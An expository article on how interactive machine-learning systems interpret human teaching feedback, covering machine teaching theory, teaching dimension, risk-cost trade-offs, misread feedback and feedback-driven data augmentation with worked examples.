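# How machine learners interpret human teaching, and how they misread it

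## Human teachers, machine learners and the step between them

Feedback interpretation is the step in interactive machine learning that turns a person's teaching into something a program can train on. The person might label an example, mark a word, give praise, pick the better of two attempts, correct an attempt or demonstrate a task. A learning algorithm works on numbers, so someone has to write a rule that converts the teaching into numbers. The rule rests on assumptions about what people mean when they teach. If a teacher means something else, the program trains on the wrong thing, even though the teacher made no mistake.

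*A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) presents a text-classification system. In one example, a teacher wants to improve how Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant for online courses, sorts students' questions into 26 intents before answering them. The teacher sees the question "How do I turn in an assignment?", labels it "submission", and marks "turn" and "in" as the important words. What should the program change in response to the label and the marked words?

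The most cautious interpretation is that this one question is about submission and nothing more follows. A bolder rule would put every question containing "turn in" in the same class. The program could also treat phrases with the same meaning, such as "submit" or "hand in", as replacements for the marked words that leave the label unchanged. It could treat the unmarked words as irrelevant, so that "Where does my group turn in the report?" counts as submission too. Or the mark could be about the program's own workings, and mean that its prediction should depend only on those two words. All of these interpretations are sensible, but they lead to different training, and some are false. For example, a program that put every question about submitting in the submission class would mislabel one of the system's own training questions, "What is the penalty for submitting work past the deadline?",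 which is labeled "late-work policy".

The word "important" has more than one meaning. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) distinguishes between sufficient and compact sets of marked words. A set is sufficient if a reader could decide from those words alone, and compact if removing any one of them would change the decision or make it hard. If a teacher marked "do I turn in", those words would be sufficient but probably not compact. People also differ in how generously they mark, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) favors pooling several people's marks over relying on one person who marks too strictly. Having the model copy the marks as closely as possible does not solve the problem, because Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found in *What to Learn, and How* that the closest match to people's marks does not necessarily give the most accurate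 labels.

### Terms

The teacher is the person who knows what the program should do and gives it feedback, usually someone without training in machine learning. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos, in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of a paralegal who has to sift tens of thousands of documents by a concept that matters in only one case. Feedback is anything the teacher gives in order to teach. The learner is the program that receives the feedback. As it does for Taneja and colleagues, the term covers both the rule that interprets the feedback and the algorithm that then learns.

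Feedback interpretation is the rule that turns a teacher's feedback into a training signal. A training signal is whatever the learning algorithm trains on, whether examples, features, penalties, rewards or probabilities. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, define feedback interpretation slightly too narrowly, as the way feedback becomes training data. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (2022), a companion paper to the Jill Watson work, lists strategies that leave the data alone and instead build new input features, penalise the model's intermediate calculations or alter the quantity that training tries to minimise.

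A user's comment to a language model may improve only the current piece of work, or developers may collect such comments and train on them, which changes the model permanently. The comment becomes a training signal only in the second case. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by this difference in persistence.

A misreading, finally, is a training signal that differs from what the teacher meant, although the teacher gave the feedback they intended to give.

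### Kinds of feedback

Cui and colleagues sort feedback into four interaction types from *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons. They use a warehouse robot that restocks shelves as their running example.

| Type | What the teacher does | With the restocking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstrates the wanted result | Shows where each item goes |
| Categorising | Picks a label or score from a fixed set | Rates a placement the robot has just made |
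| Sorting | Puts options in order of preference | Ranks several possible shelf positions |
| Evaluating | Judges or corrects parts of an attempt | Adjusts a grasp that looks unstable |

Researchers often call praise and blame "evaluative feedback", but a thumbs-up belongs under categorising, because the teacher picks one of two fixed responses to the whole attempt. The line between evaluating and categorising is also not clear-cut. Koppol and colleagues treat marking the parts of an image that justify a caption as evaluating, while Taneja and colleagues treat the nearly identical act of marking the words that justify a label as categorising.

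The type of an interaction largely determines what else the teacher could have done, though not how a learner should interpret it. For an attempt of ten steps, a teacher who gives the whole attempt a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has two possible responses, while one who marks every step good or bad has 1,024. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build a general theory on this point. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice whose meaning depends on the options the teacher passed over. Switching a robot off is informative because the teacher could have let it carry on. A comparison shows the options on the screen, but a demonstration doesn't list them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions about what the teacher wants.

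### Two fields called machine teaching

Two groups of researchers use the phrase "machine teaching", and they are working on different problems.

In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) start from the premise that far more people need machine-learning models than know how to build them. They define machine teaching as research that tries to make the teacher more productive, whereas machine-learning research tries to improve the learner. They compare the learning algorithm to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Just as a programmer can work without knowing how the compiler works, a teacher should be able to supply labels, features and other knowledge without knowing which algorithm will use them. They accept that the resulting models will perform somewhat worse than if an expert had tuned the algorithm by hand. They also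 expect teachers to change their minds. For example, someone teaching a program to find web pages about gardening may first count botanical gardens as examples and later decide against it.

*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines machine teaching as the problem of finding the best training set when the learning algorithm and the target are both already known. The standard illustration comes from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018). A learner has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1, with everything below it negative and everything above it positive. To get within 0.001 of the truth, a learner that receives random labelled examples needs on the order of a thousand. A learner that chooses its own questions needs around ten, since each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just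 above. The general problem is to balance the learner's remaining error against the effort of providing the examples. The teacher need not be a person, or even friendly. An attacker who sends a spam filter specially designed emails to shift its threshold is solving the same problem.

Wall and colleagues, who work in Simard's tradition, state that Zhu's definition addresses a different problem from theirs. In Zhu's basic setting, the teacher knows exactly what the learner will do with each example and can plan around it. Simard's approach deliberately hides these details from the teacher, which makes teaching easier but also makes misreadings easier to miss. Researchers have begun to combine the two lines of work. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects informative teaching material as Zhu does, but its material includes demonstrations, comparisons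 and corrections, which the learner interprets using Jeon and colleagues' account of feedback as choice.

### What the learning algorithm works with

Most learning algorithms train by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how badly the model's current predictions fit the training signal. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives the correct label "submission" a probability of 0.9 for the question about turning in an assignment, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total loss over all examples. A designer can add other terms to this total, such as a penalty that grows when the model relies on words the teacher did not mark.

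Learners that act, rather than sort things, usually come under reinforcement learning. In a task from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues' *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), a virtual dog on a grid of tiles has to reach a yellow tile without walking through green ones. The state is the learner's situation, here the tile the dog stands on. An action is something the learner can do in that state, such as step left. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, often expressed as probabilities. A reward is a number that arrives after an action, and a standard reinforcement learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

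The discount factor, written γ, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward that comes *t* steps later is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 7.29 now. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and with γ at 1, distant rewards count as much as immediate ones.

Some learners use feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants. They rely on Bayes' rule, which sets out how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief:

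P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. On the right, P(target) is how probable each possible target seemed beforehand, and P(feedback | target) is how likely a teacher with that target would be to give this feedback. This second term is the teacher model, the learner's assumption about how people with a given intention behave. Although the rule itself is a theorem, the teacher model is a guess about people, and the learner can misread feedback when that guess is wrong.

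### Why teaching fails

When a learner does the wrong thing, the teacher may be at fault. People click the wrong label, rush because they are paid per item, or change their idea of the target halfway through, as in the botanical gardens example.

The fault may also lie with the algorithm. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher wants to convey a straight line through the origin with slope 2 and gives one correct point, x = 1 and y = 2, which needs no interpretation. Ordinary regression recovers the slope. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large slopes to the loss, gives a slope of 1 when the penalty weight is 1. To get a slope of 2 from it, the teacher would have to claim that y is 4.

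Misreading is the remaining case. Suppose the teacher of the Jill Watson classifier also marks "How" as unimportant, meaning only that it was not the reason for the label, but the learner's rule is that other words may replace unimportant ones. The learner could then produce "When do I turn in an assignment?" and train on it as a question about submission, although the system has a separate class for important dates. The teacher's marks were fair, but an algorithm that learns this example perfectly will have learned something false. A rough test for misreading is to keep the feedback the same and change only the learner's rule for interpreting it. If the fault goes away, it was probably a misreading.

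An older classification of errors shows why this case needs its own name. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proved that when people teach a system with labels and features, every wrong prediction has one of four sources: a wrong label in the training set, a learner that cannot represent the distinction it needs, a learner that fails to find a fitting answer available to it, or a gap that one more correct example would close. Misreading is absent because in Meek's setting the algorithm receives labels and features just as the teacher gave them. The invented "When" question would count there as a labelling error and be attributed to the teacher, who never wrote it. Meek also showed that a program cannot in general tell a wrong label from a missing feature, since either could explain why two items that look identical to it carry different labels. A list of wrong predictions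 will therefore seldom reveal a misreading unless someone also inspects how the learner interpreted the feedback.

More teaching does not reliably correct a misreading either. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) studies learners that sometimes make mistakes when checking whether a candidate answer fits an example. If the mistakes do not depend on the candidate and happen less than half the time, extra examples cannot reduce the chance of success for a learner that allows for such mistakes. This guarantee does not cover misreadings, because a learner with a wrong rule for interpreting the teaching can err in the same direction every time.

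The hard case for this three-way division is a teacher who praises a poor action because it is better than what came before. MacGlashan and colleagues found people doing this: the first step of a clumsy detour tended to earn the virtual dog praise if it had previously walked straight through the green tiles, and blame if it had been behaving better. Some learners would treat that praise as a mistake by the teacher. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on an algorithm called Advise, which treats each response as a judgment of "right" or "wrong" that is correct with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9 and the learner starts out undecided between two targets, the detour and the shortest clean route, then praising the detour's first step once moves its belief in the detour from 0.5 to 0.9. But a teacher who praises improvement would have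 praised that step under either target, since both routes are better than walking through the green tiles. Praise from such a teacher carries no information about which route is wanted, so the belief should stay at 0.5.

By the definition above, this is a misreading, because the teacher meant "better" and said so, but the learner trained as if the praise meant "correct". That judgment depends on what the teacher was told. If the instructions had been to praise only steps on the best route, the same praise would be the teacher's error and the learner's rule would be sound. Some teachers will also have had nothing so definite in mind, in which case the learner can't have misread what they meant.

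A learner can interpret feedback correctly and still learn the wrong behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that interprets praise as a comment on how an action compares with the learner's current behaviour. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour even when the teacher gives exactly this kind of feedback. The fault is in the algorithm, and they fixed it with a modified version that provably converges.

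## Teaching risk and teaching cost

More teaching usually leaves a learner with fewer errors, but it takes more of the teacher's time. Zhu and colleagues write this trade-off as an optimisation problem, and Taneja and colleagues adopt it for human teachers:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ) + η · TeachingCost(D)

subject to θ = MachineLearning(D)

D is everything the teacher gives the learner, in the simplest case a set of labelled examples. θ (theta) is the set of numbers the learner learns in training, such as the slope of a line or the weights of a neural network. MachineLearning is the learner's whole procedure for getting from D to θ.

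TeachingRisk measures the error of the taught learner. If the teacher can write the target down as numbers, the risk can be the distance between θ and those numbers. Otherwise, the teacher can count the learner's mistakes on a set of test items. Research on learners that lack some of the teacher's concepts also uses "teaching risk" in a narrower sense. TeachingCost measures effort, often as the number of examples, and η (eta) converts units of cost into units of risk. If cost counts examples and η is 0.01, an extra example is worth giving only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01.

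Two variants omit η. The teacher can set an acceptable error and minimize the teaching cost of reaching it, or set a limit on teaching cost and minimize the error within that limit.

MachineLearning includes the interpretation of feedback, so the second line expands to θ = Algorithm(Interpretation(D)). A teacher who assumes the wrong interpretation will choose feedback that suits a different learner.

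### Why the problem is hard

The learner's training is usually itself an optimisation, a search for the θ with the lowest loss on D, so the teacher's problem has two levels. To evaluate one candidate D, the teacher has to train the learner on it or predict what training would produce. There are also a great many candidates. A pool of 160 pictures, for example, contains more than two quadrillion sets of ten.

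Zhu and colleagues point out that even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Trying every subset of the available examples takes time that roughly doubles with each example added to the pool. Some special cases still have exact solutions, and for others, a method that adds one good example at a time comes provably close to the best set.

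### Teaching dimension

An older version of the problem asks only how few examples are enough. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, start from a fixed list C of concepts, where a concept is a rule that sorts items into positive and negative. A teaching sequence for a concept is a series of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other on the list. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that needs the most examples:

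TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

In terms of the risk-cost formula, the cost is the number of examples, and any remaining doubt about the concept counts as infinite risk.

Suppose a mail filter can use ten yes-or-no features and should flag a message only if it has three of them: an attachment, a link and an unknown sender. The teacher can show that the other seven features don't matter with two flagged messages that differ in all seven. Three unflagged messages, each missing a different required feature but having the other two, show that all three are required, which brings the total to five examples. For rules of this kind with r relevant features out of n, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1.

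Each example rules out the concepts that would label it differently, and the teacher needs the smallest set of examples that rules out every wrong concept. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding that set is the same as the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

The number of examples a teacher needs can depend heavily on whether the learner is considering one particular concept. Suppose there are 500 items and 501 possible concepts. One concept accepts every item, and each of the other 500 rejects only one item, a different one in each case. To teach "accept everything", the teacher has to show all 500 items, because each one rules out only one other concept. Without "accept everything" among the possibilities, a single negative example would be enough to teach any of the remaining concepts. So a teacher who doesn't know which concepts the learner is considering can't tell whether one example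 is enough or all 500 are needed.

Goldman and Kearns require a teaching sequence to work for every learner whose answer fits the examples it has seen. They wanted to stop the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which, say, the third item stands for the third concept. The requirement also means that the teacher doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. The teacher still needs the list of concepts, and the learner has to take the labels at face value.

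### A threshold between 0 and 1

Suppose the items are numbers from 0 to 1, and the teacher wants the learner to label everything at or above 0.6 as positive. Risk is the distance between the learner's threshold and 0.6, and cost is the number of examples. The learner starts with a threshold of 0.5 and keeps it until it has seen at least one positive and one negative example. It then moves the threshold to the midpoint between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one.

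Without teaching, the risk is 0.1. If the teacher shows 0.58 as negative and 0.62 as positive, the learner moves to exactly 0.6 and the risk falls to 0, at a cost of 2η. The two examples are worth giving only if 2η < 0.1, or η < 0.05. A single example would not help this learner, and a third would add cost without any benefit.

Every pair centred on 0.6, such as 0.2 and 1.0, teaches this learner exactly and at the same teaching cost, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

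Suppose the teacher is wrong about the learner, which actually puts its threshold just above the highest negative example. This rule is also reasonable and fits every example the teacher gives.

| | No teaching | 0.58 and 0.62 | 0.2 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 2η | 2η |
| Midpoint learner: threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Midpoint learner: risk | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest-negative learner: threshold | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
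| Highest-negative learner: risk | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

With the wide pair, the second learner ends up four times as far from the target as it was before teaching. A teacher who was certain that the learner was a midpoint learner would have expected a risk of 0 from both pairs.

The two pairs differ in expected risk once the teacher is unsure which learner it faces. If the teacher thinks there is a 10% chance of facing the second learner, the expected risk is 0.002 for the narrow pair and 0.04 for the wide one. Above a 25% chance, the wide pair is worse than no teaching, even if effort isn't counted. The narrow pair also limits the risk from learners the teacher hasn't thought of, because any threshold that fits it lies within 0.02 of the target, compared with 0.4 for the wide pair.

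The narrow pair, however, requires the teacher to know the target precisely. A teacher who can only place the boundary somewhere between 0.55 and 0.65 may well mislabel 0.58 or 0.62, but is unlikely to mislabel 0.2 or 1.0.

### What the teacher has to know

To solve the problem as written, a teacher needs to know the target, the learner's procedure and the price of effort.

Non-experts usually know the target well enough to teach it. Zhu and colleagues describe a person who wants a program to extract certain information from web documents. The person can recognise the right results and supply good examples, but couldn't write down the parameters of a model that finds them. Not knowing the parameters is no obstacle if the risk is a count of mistakes on test items, but it becomes one if the teacher's idea of the target changes during the teaching, as in the gardening example.

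A non-expert, almost by definition, doesn't know the learner's procedure. Interfaces in Simard's tradition hide the algorithm on purpose, which often hides the interpretation rule too.

Few teachers could put a number on η either, because it is hard to say how much less error would justify another minute of teaching before seeing what a minute achieves. The version with a fixed budget suits them better, since people can say how long they are willing to spend.

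One way to supply the missing knowledge is to train the teacher. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 novices teach a robot arm to reach a point by using a slider to reward eight movements, the minimum this learner needs to compute its parameters. The ideal reward fell as the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement increased. Surprisingly, the direction of a movement made no difference, and one large movement that landed right on the target deserved the lowest reward of all, because the reward was meant to discourage large movements.

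Half of the novices saw the ideal reward next to their own while they practised. Afterwards, the error in their rewards was 83% lower and the error in the robot's path was 89% lower. The other half did not improve significantly. On a second skill that neither group had practised, the trained novices' reward error fell by 64%, but the improvement in the robot's movements was not statistically significant.

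An untrained person who gives a high reward to a movement that reaches the target probably means "that worked", but the learner trains on the reward as a combined score for distance and effort. Sun and colleagues fixed this mismatch by changing the teacher, although a designer could also try changing how the learner interprets the reward.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

How much harm a wrong belief does depends on what it is about. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that keeps a score for each candidate rule. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 minus the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that reduces the expected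 error to at most ε.

Suppose first that the teacher misjudges the starting scores, which represent what the learner believed before the teaching. If the teacher's estimate of every score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner's error is at most

ε · (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If estimates are off by up to 20% in either direction, an intended error of 0.001 becomes at most 0.0015. The number of examples is also no larger than a fully informed teacher would need to meet a somewhat stricter error limit.

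There is no such protection against misjudging the learning rate. Devidze and colleagues show that, for any given misjudgment, there are tasks on which the learner's final error is at least one half.

A teacher's mistake about the learning rate compounds with every example, while a mistake about the starting score stays the same size. A teacher who believes the learning rate is 0.5 expects ten contradicting examples to shrink a wrong rule's score to about a thousandth of its starting value. If the rate is really 0.1, about a third of the score remains after ten examples, and the teacher would need 66 to shrink it to a thousandth.

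Devidze and colleagues also ran simulations in which a learner had to tell moths from butterflies, with 160 labelled pictures and 67 candidate rules. Teaching still worked well when the starting scores were off by as much as 80%. Overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, while underestimating it could make the teaching set very large. Most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong time, so they suggest measuring the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop. Teachers still did well with labels for only half the pictures, or with a slightly distorted view of the features the learner used. The proofs for those two cases also assume, roughly, that small changes to an item seldom change how the candidate rules label it.

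Devidze and colleagues don't cover misread feedback, but it looks more like a wrong learning rate than a wrong starting score. A teacher who is wrong about how the learner interprets a marked word repeats the mistake with every word marked, so the errors probably accumulate.

When a teacher's idea of what the learner knows is out of date, the mistake is closer to the milder kind. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies teachers who take turns and don't see one another's lessons. Each lesson is a pair of arrangements, such as two table settings, with the better one marked. The teacher picks the pair that should rule out the most wrong ideas about what makes a good arrangement. A learner that picks its own questions can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities each time, on average. A teacher who knows the answer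 can rule out more than half, but may waste rounds on things another teacher has already taught.

In their simulations, the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed level of agreement with the target grew in proportion to the number of features. With 20 features, the learner needed about 32 rounds when it chose the questions, 16 with fully informed teachers and 22 with teachers whose knowledge was outdated. The outdated teachers thus lost a good part of their advantage. They needed about 19 rounds when the learner began each teacher's turn with an example of what it had learned, chosen to correct as much of that teacher's outdated picture as possible.

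Mirenzi and Admoni then tested such corrections on 101 people who shared the teaching with a simulated partner. The corrections improved the learner's final agreement with the target only slightly, by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The simulated teachers always knew how the learner would respond to a pair, so these results don't show what happens when a teacher mispredicts the response.

A teacher may also not know where the learner tends to make mistakes. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* describes an experiment in which GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, had to work out which of the numbers 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divided a given example. The researchers first measured how often the model made mistakes when it checked each divisor separately. Examples on which it seldom made these mistakes led to the wrong answer less than 10% of the time. A teacher who ignored the mistakes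 risked choosing an example with an error rate above 50%, and some examples had an error rate of 100%. The researchers used a small model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task.

A teacher may know neither how the learner represents items nor which rules it considers. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, without interacting with the learner, such a teacher can do no better than provide random examples. In Zhu and colleagues' threshold task, the learner needs about a thousand random examples, compared with two chosen by a teacher who knows the learner.

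### Asking the learner, or hedging

Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that a teacher who can see how the learner responds can efficiently find a set of examples close to the best one. Feedback matters in other settings too. In Liu, Dai and colleagues' *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), teacher and learner describe the same items by different features, and the teacher gives the learner exams to estimate what it has learned. With these exams, the teacher can provably get the learner to its target faster than ordinary training would. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) considers a learner whose constraints prevent it from copying everything it sees. A teacher who doesn't know the constraints and gets no response from the learner can generally do no better than ignore them.

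In the threshold example, a single exam question is enough to tell the two learners apart. After the pair 0.2 and 1.0, the teacher asks about 0.4. The midpoint learner answers "negative" and the other learner answers "positive". The teacher should ask before correcting anything, because the same correction affects the two learners differently. Adding 0.58 as a negative example would bring the second learner from 0.2 to 0.58, close to the target, but it would move the midpoint learner, which was already right, to 0.79.

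If no exam is possible, the teacher can hedge. Zhu and colleagues describe minimising either the average risk across the learners the teacher might be facing or the highest risk among them. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) offers some support for averaging. In that study, a teacher that saw only a little of a learner's behaviour and wrongly assumed the learner was highly rational would have done better to give the demonstration that worked best on average across all the learners. A teacher with an accurate model of the learner's behaviour still outperformed those that took no account of the individual learner.

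Guarding against the worst case takes extra examples. In Zhu, Liu and Lopes's *No Learner Left Behind*, a teacher has to give the same examples to a whole class of learners. The same mathematics applies to a teacher who has one learner but doesn't know which of these it is. Each learner estimates an average, starting from its own initial guess. If the teacher knows the guess, one example is enough, however wrong the guess is. If the teacher knows only the range of possible guesses, the number of examples needed grows with the range. If the learners give their initial guess as much weight as one example and the teacher accepts an error of 0.1, one example is enough for a range of up to 0.4, but a range of 1 takes four examples and a range of 2 takes nine. Even with more examples, two ridge-regression learners with different penalty weights can't both learn the same nonzero slope exactly from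 the same finite set.

The learner can sometimes adjust for a teacher's wrong assumption about it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher wants to convey a slope of 1 and assumes the learner uses ridge regression with a penalty weight of 1, so the teacher provides the point x = 1, y = 2. The learner's penalty weight is actually 2, so it arrives at a slope of 2/3. If the learner knows what the teacher assumed, it can convert the point to x = 1, y = 3 before training and arrive at exactly 1. This conversion is a form of feedback interpretation, and it only helps if the learner is right about the teacher's assumption.

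Teaching can still be worthwhile when the teacher has an imprecise model of the learner. Zhu (2015) reports an experiment in which people had to find a boundary at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those trained on examples computed from a simplified model of human memory scored 72.5% on a test, against 69.8% for those trained on random examples, a small but statistically significant difference.

### What counts as cost

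The best teaching method can depend on whether we measure teaching effort in examples or in time. Suppose a learner needs 200 labeled examples to reach some level of accuracy, but only 50 if the teacher also marks the important words. If each marked example takes six times as long as a plain label, the 50 marked examples take as long as 300 labels, so marking is slower. Richer feedback saves time only if it cuts the number of examples by a larger factor than it lengthens each one. In Taneja and colleagues' experiment, the richer feedback took four to eight times as long per example, and the full system's lead over its stripped-down versions largely disappeared once the researchers measured effort in minutes.

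The weight η has to change along with the unit of teaching cost, because keeping the same number would change the problem being solved. If each example takes ten seconds, a weight of 0.01 per example is the same as 0.06 per minute.

The same caution applies to Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, which count rounds. Fully informed teachers needed half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. But in a teacher-led round, a person has to build two arrangements by dragging objects into place, while in a learner-led round they only choose between two existing ones. If building a pair takes more than twice as long as answering a question, the learner-led method is faster. For teachers with outdated knowledge, the threshold is about one and a half times as long.

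Measuring teaching cost in minutes would also distinguish the two pairs in the threshold example, which contain the same number of examples. People can probably label 0.2 and 1.0 at a glance but need some thought to label 0.58 and 0.62. A teacher who wants to save time will therefore be drawn to the wide pair, which does the most damage if the learner uses a different rule.

Sun and colleagues' budget of eight rewards leaves out the five practice phases in which the novices learned how to give them. For someone teaching a single skill, the practice could easily take more effort than it saves. It makes more sense for someone who will teach many skills, provided that what they learned carries over to new ones. Sun and colleagues' evidence that it does is good for the quality of the rewards, but weaker for the robot's resulting behavior.

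## Feedback turned into extra training data

If a teacher marks part of an example as unimportant, the learner can change that part, keep the label and train on the result as a new example. Making new examples from old ones is called data augmentation. Most augmentation involves no teacher. A program that classifies photos may flip or crop them at random, assuming that a flipped photo of a cat still shows a cat. In the methods below, a person's feedback determines what may change.

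Let r stand for the part of an example that matters, u for the part the teacher marked as unimportant, and y for the label. From the example (r, u) the learner makes

(r, u′) with label y, for each u′ in U

where U is a set of replacements for u. The teacher chooses u, but the designer's rule chooses U, and the teacher may never see it. Each new example is therefore a claim about the teacher, namely that they would have given (r, u′) the same label. Someone who marks a mug's color as unimportant has surely agreed to red and blue mugs. Have they also agreed to a transparent one?

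For a learner that acts, the best action takes the place of the label, and the corresponding assumption is that changing features irrelevant to the task doesn't change that action. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this "optimality invariance" in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*.

### Replacing words

In Taneja and colleagues' system for the Jill Watson classifier, the teacher picks one of the questions for which the learner's predictions are least certain. The screen shows the five most probable labels and, for each word, how much deleting it shifts the prediction. The teacher then gives the correct label, marks some words as unimportant and others as important, and approves replacements for the important ones.

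The suggested replacements come from WordNet (a dictionary of synonyms), from a list of word forms, and from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. For "turn" in "How do I turn in an assignment?", the teacher approves the suggestions "turn over", "give", "submit" and "put", but not "participate" or "qualify". The learner makes a new sentence with each approved replacement and labels it "submission".

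When the teacher marks a word as unimportant, the learner hides it, has BERT fill the gap, and makes a new sentence with each of BERT's three most probable words. Nobody checks the new sentences. Words the teacher left unmarked stay as they are.

If the learner changes one word at a time, it gets nine new sentences from three unimportant words and four more from the approved replacements for "turn". Feedback from one of the two teachers in the experiment averaged about 16 variations per example, which turned some 200 marked questions into more than 3,000.

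Some of the variations are clumsy. The teacher replaces single words, so swapping "turn" for "submit" in "How do I turn in an assignment?" produces "How do I submit in an assignment?" A later web version has the same limit. Taneja and colleagues point out that a teacher can't use it to replace "New York Stock Exchange" with "Wall Street", though working word by word keeps the task simple.

In the experiment, the learner started with 5,600 questions generated from templates. One teacher then taught it 205 examples in 315 minutes, and the other taught it 216 in 174 minutes. The test set was 317 real questions put to Jill Watson, which the researchers labeled by hand. They compared the system with ordinary labeling, in which examples arrive in random order, and with active learning, in which the learner picks the examples it finds most confusing. They simulated both by revealing labels they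 already had.

For the same number of examples, the error rate with marked words was 4.2% lower than with active learning alone and 14.9% lower than with ordinary labeling. These are relative reductions, and the 4.2% is small, amounting to fewer than seven test questions unless active learning got more than half of the test wrong. Most of the 14.9% comes from active learning rather than the marks, since active learning alone had an error rate 11.2% lower than ordinary labeling.

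There is better evidence that the content of the variations matters. When the researchers made 16 variations per example by randomly inserting, swapping, deleting and replacing words, the error rate was 11% higher. The system also outperformed a model trained on all 28,100 template questions by 0.94 percentage points. The templates probably lack some of the wordings that the teachers approved.

The comparison changes if we measure teaching in minutes. The slower teacher spent about 92 seconds on each example and the faster one about 48, while a plain label took around ten. Ordinary labeling was ahead at first because it covered a wider variety of questions in the same time, but the system ended with the lowest error of the three methods for the time spent. The faster teacher made about as much progress per minute as the slower one, which suggests that deliberating longer over the marks didn't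 help much.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which feedback was doing the work, using the slower teacher's data.

| Version | Unimportant words | Important words | Error after the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Baseline |
| Unimportant words added | BERT's top three | Unchanged | Slightly below the baseline |
| Unchecked synonyms added | BERT's top three | Words that both BERT and WordNet suggest | Slightly higher than without the synonyms |
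| Full system | BERT's top three | Replacements the teacher approved | Lowest |

Replacing important words helped only when a person had approved the replacements, and agreement between a dictionary and a language model wasn't an adequate substitute. But approving replacements took 72% of this teacher's time, compared with 19% for marking unimportant words and 9% for marking important ones. As a result, the full system clearly outperforms the other versions given the same number of examples, but its advantage is hard to see given the same amount of teaching time.

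Both teachers were authors of the study, and they acknowledge that this may have favored their system. This seriously limits what the study can show about misreading, because an author knows that BERT will replace any word marked as unimportant and can avoid marking a word when replacing it would do damage. An outside teacher would know only that the word seemed unimportant. The experiment therefore measures how well augmentation works when the teacher already knows the learner's interpretation rule.

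### Changing parts of an image

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) had earlier used the same idea to correct a learner that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. In their method, CAIPI, the learner shows its prediction and highlights the parts of the item that contributed most to it. If the prediction is right but a highlighted part is irrelevant, the user marks that part. The program then makes several copies of the item in which the marked part has random or substituted content, and adds them to the training set with the same label.

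A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose the learner scores an image as

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b

where φ₁ measures something relevant, φ₂ measures something irrelevant, and the learner has to find the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Two copies of an image have the same φ₁, but φ₂ is 0 in one and 5 in the other. If both must get the same score, then 5w₂ = 0, so w₂ is 0 and the learner ignores the irrelevant feature. Real training only requires both copies to score well enough for their label, so the copies push w₂ toward 0 without forcing it all the way.

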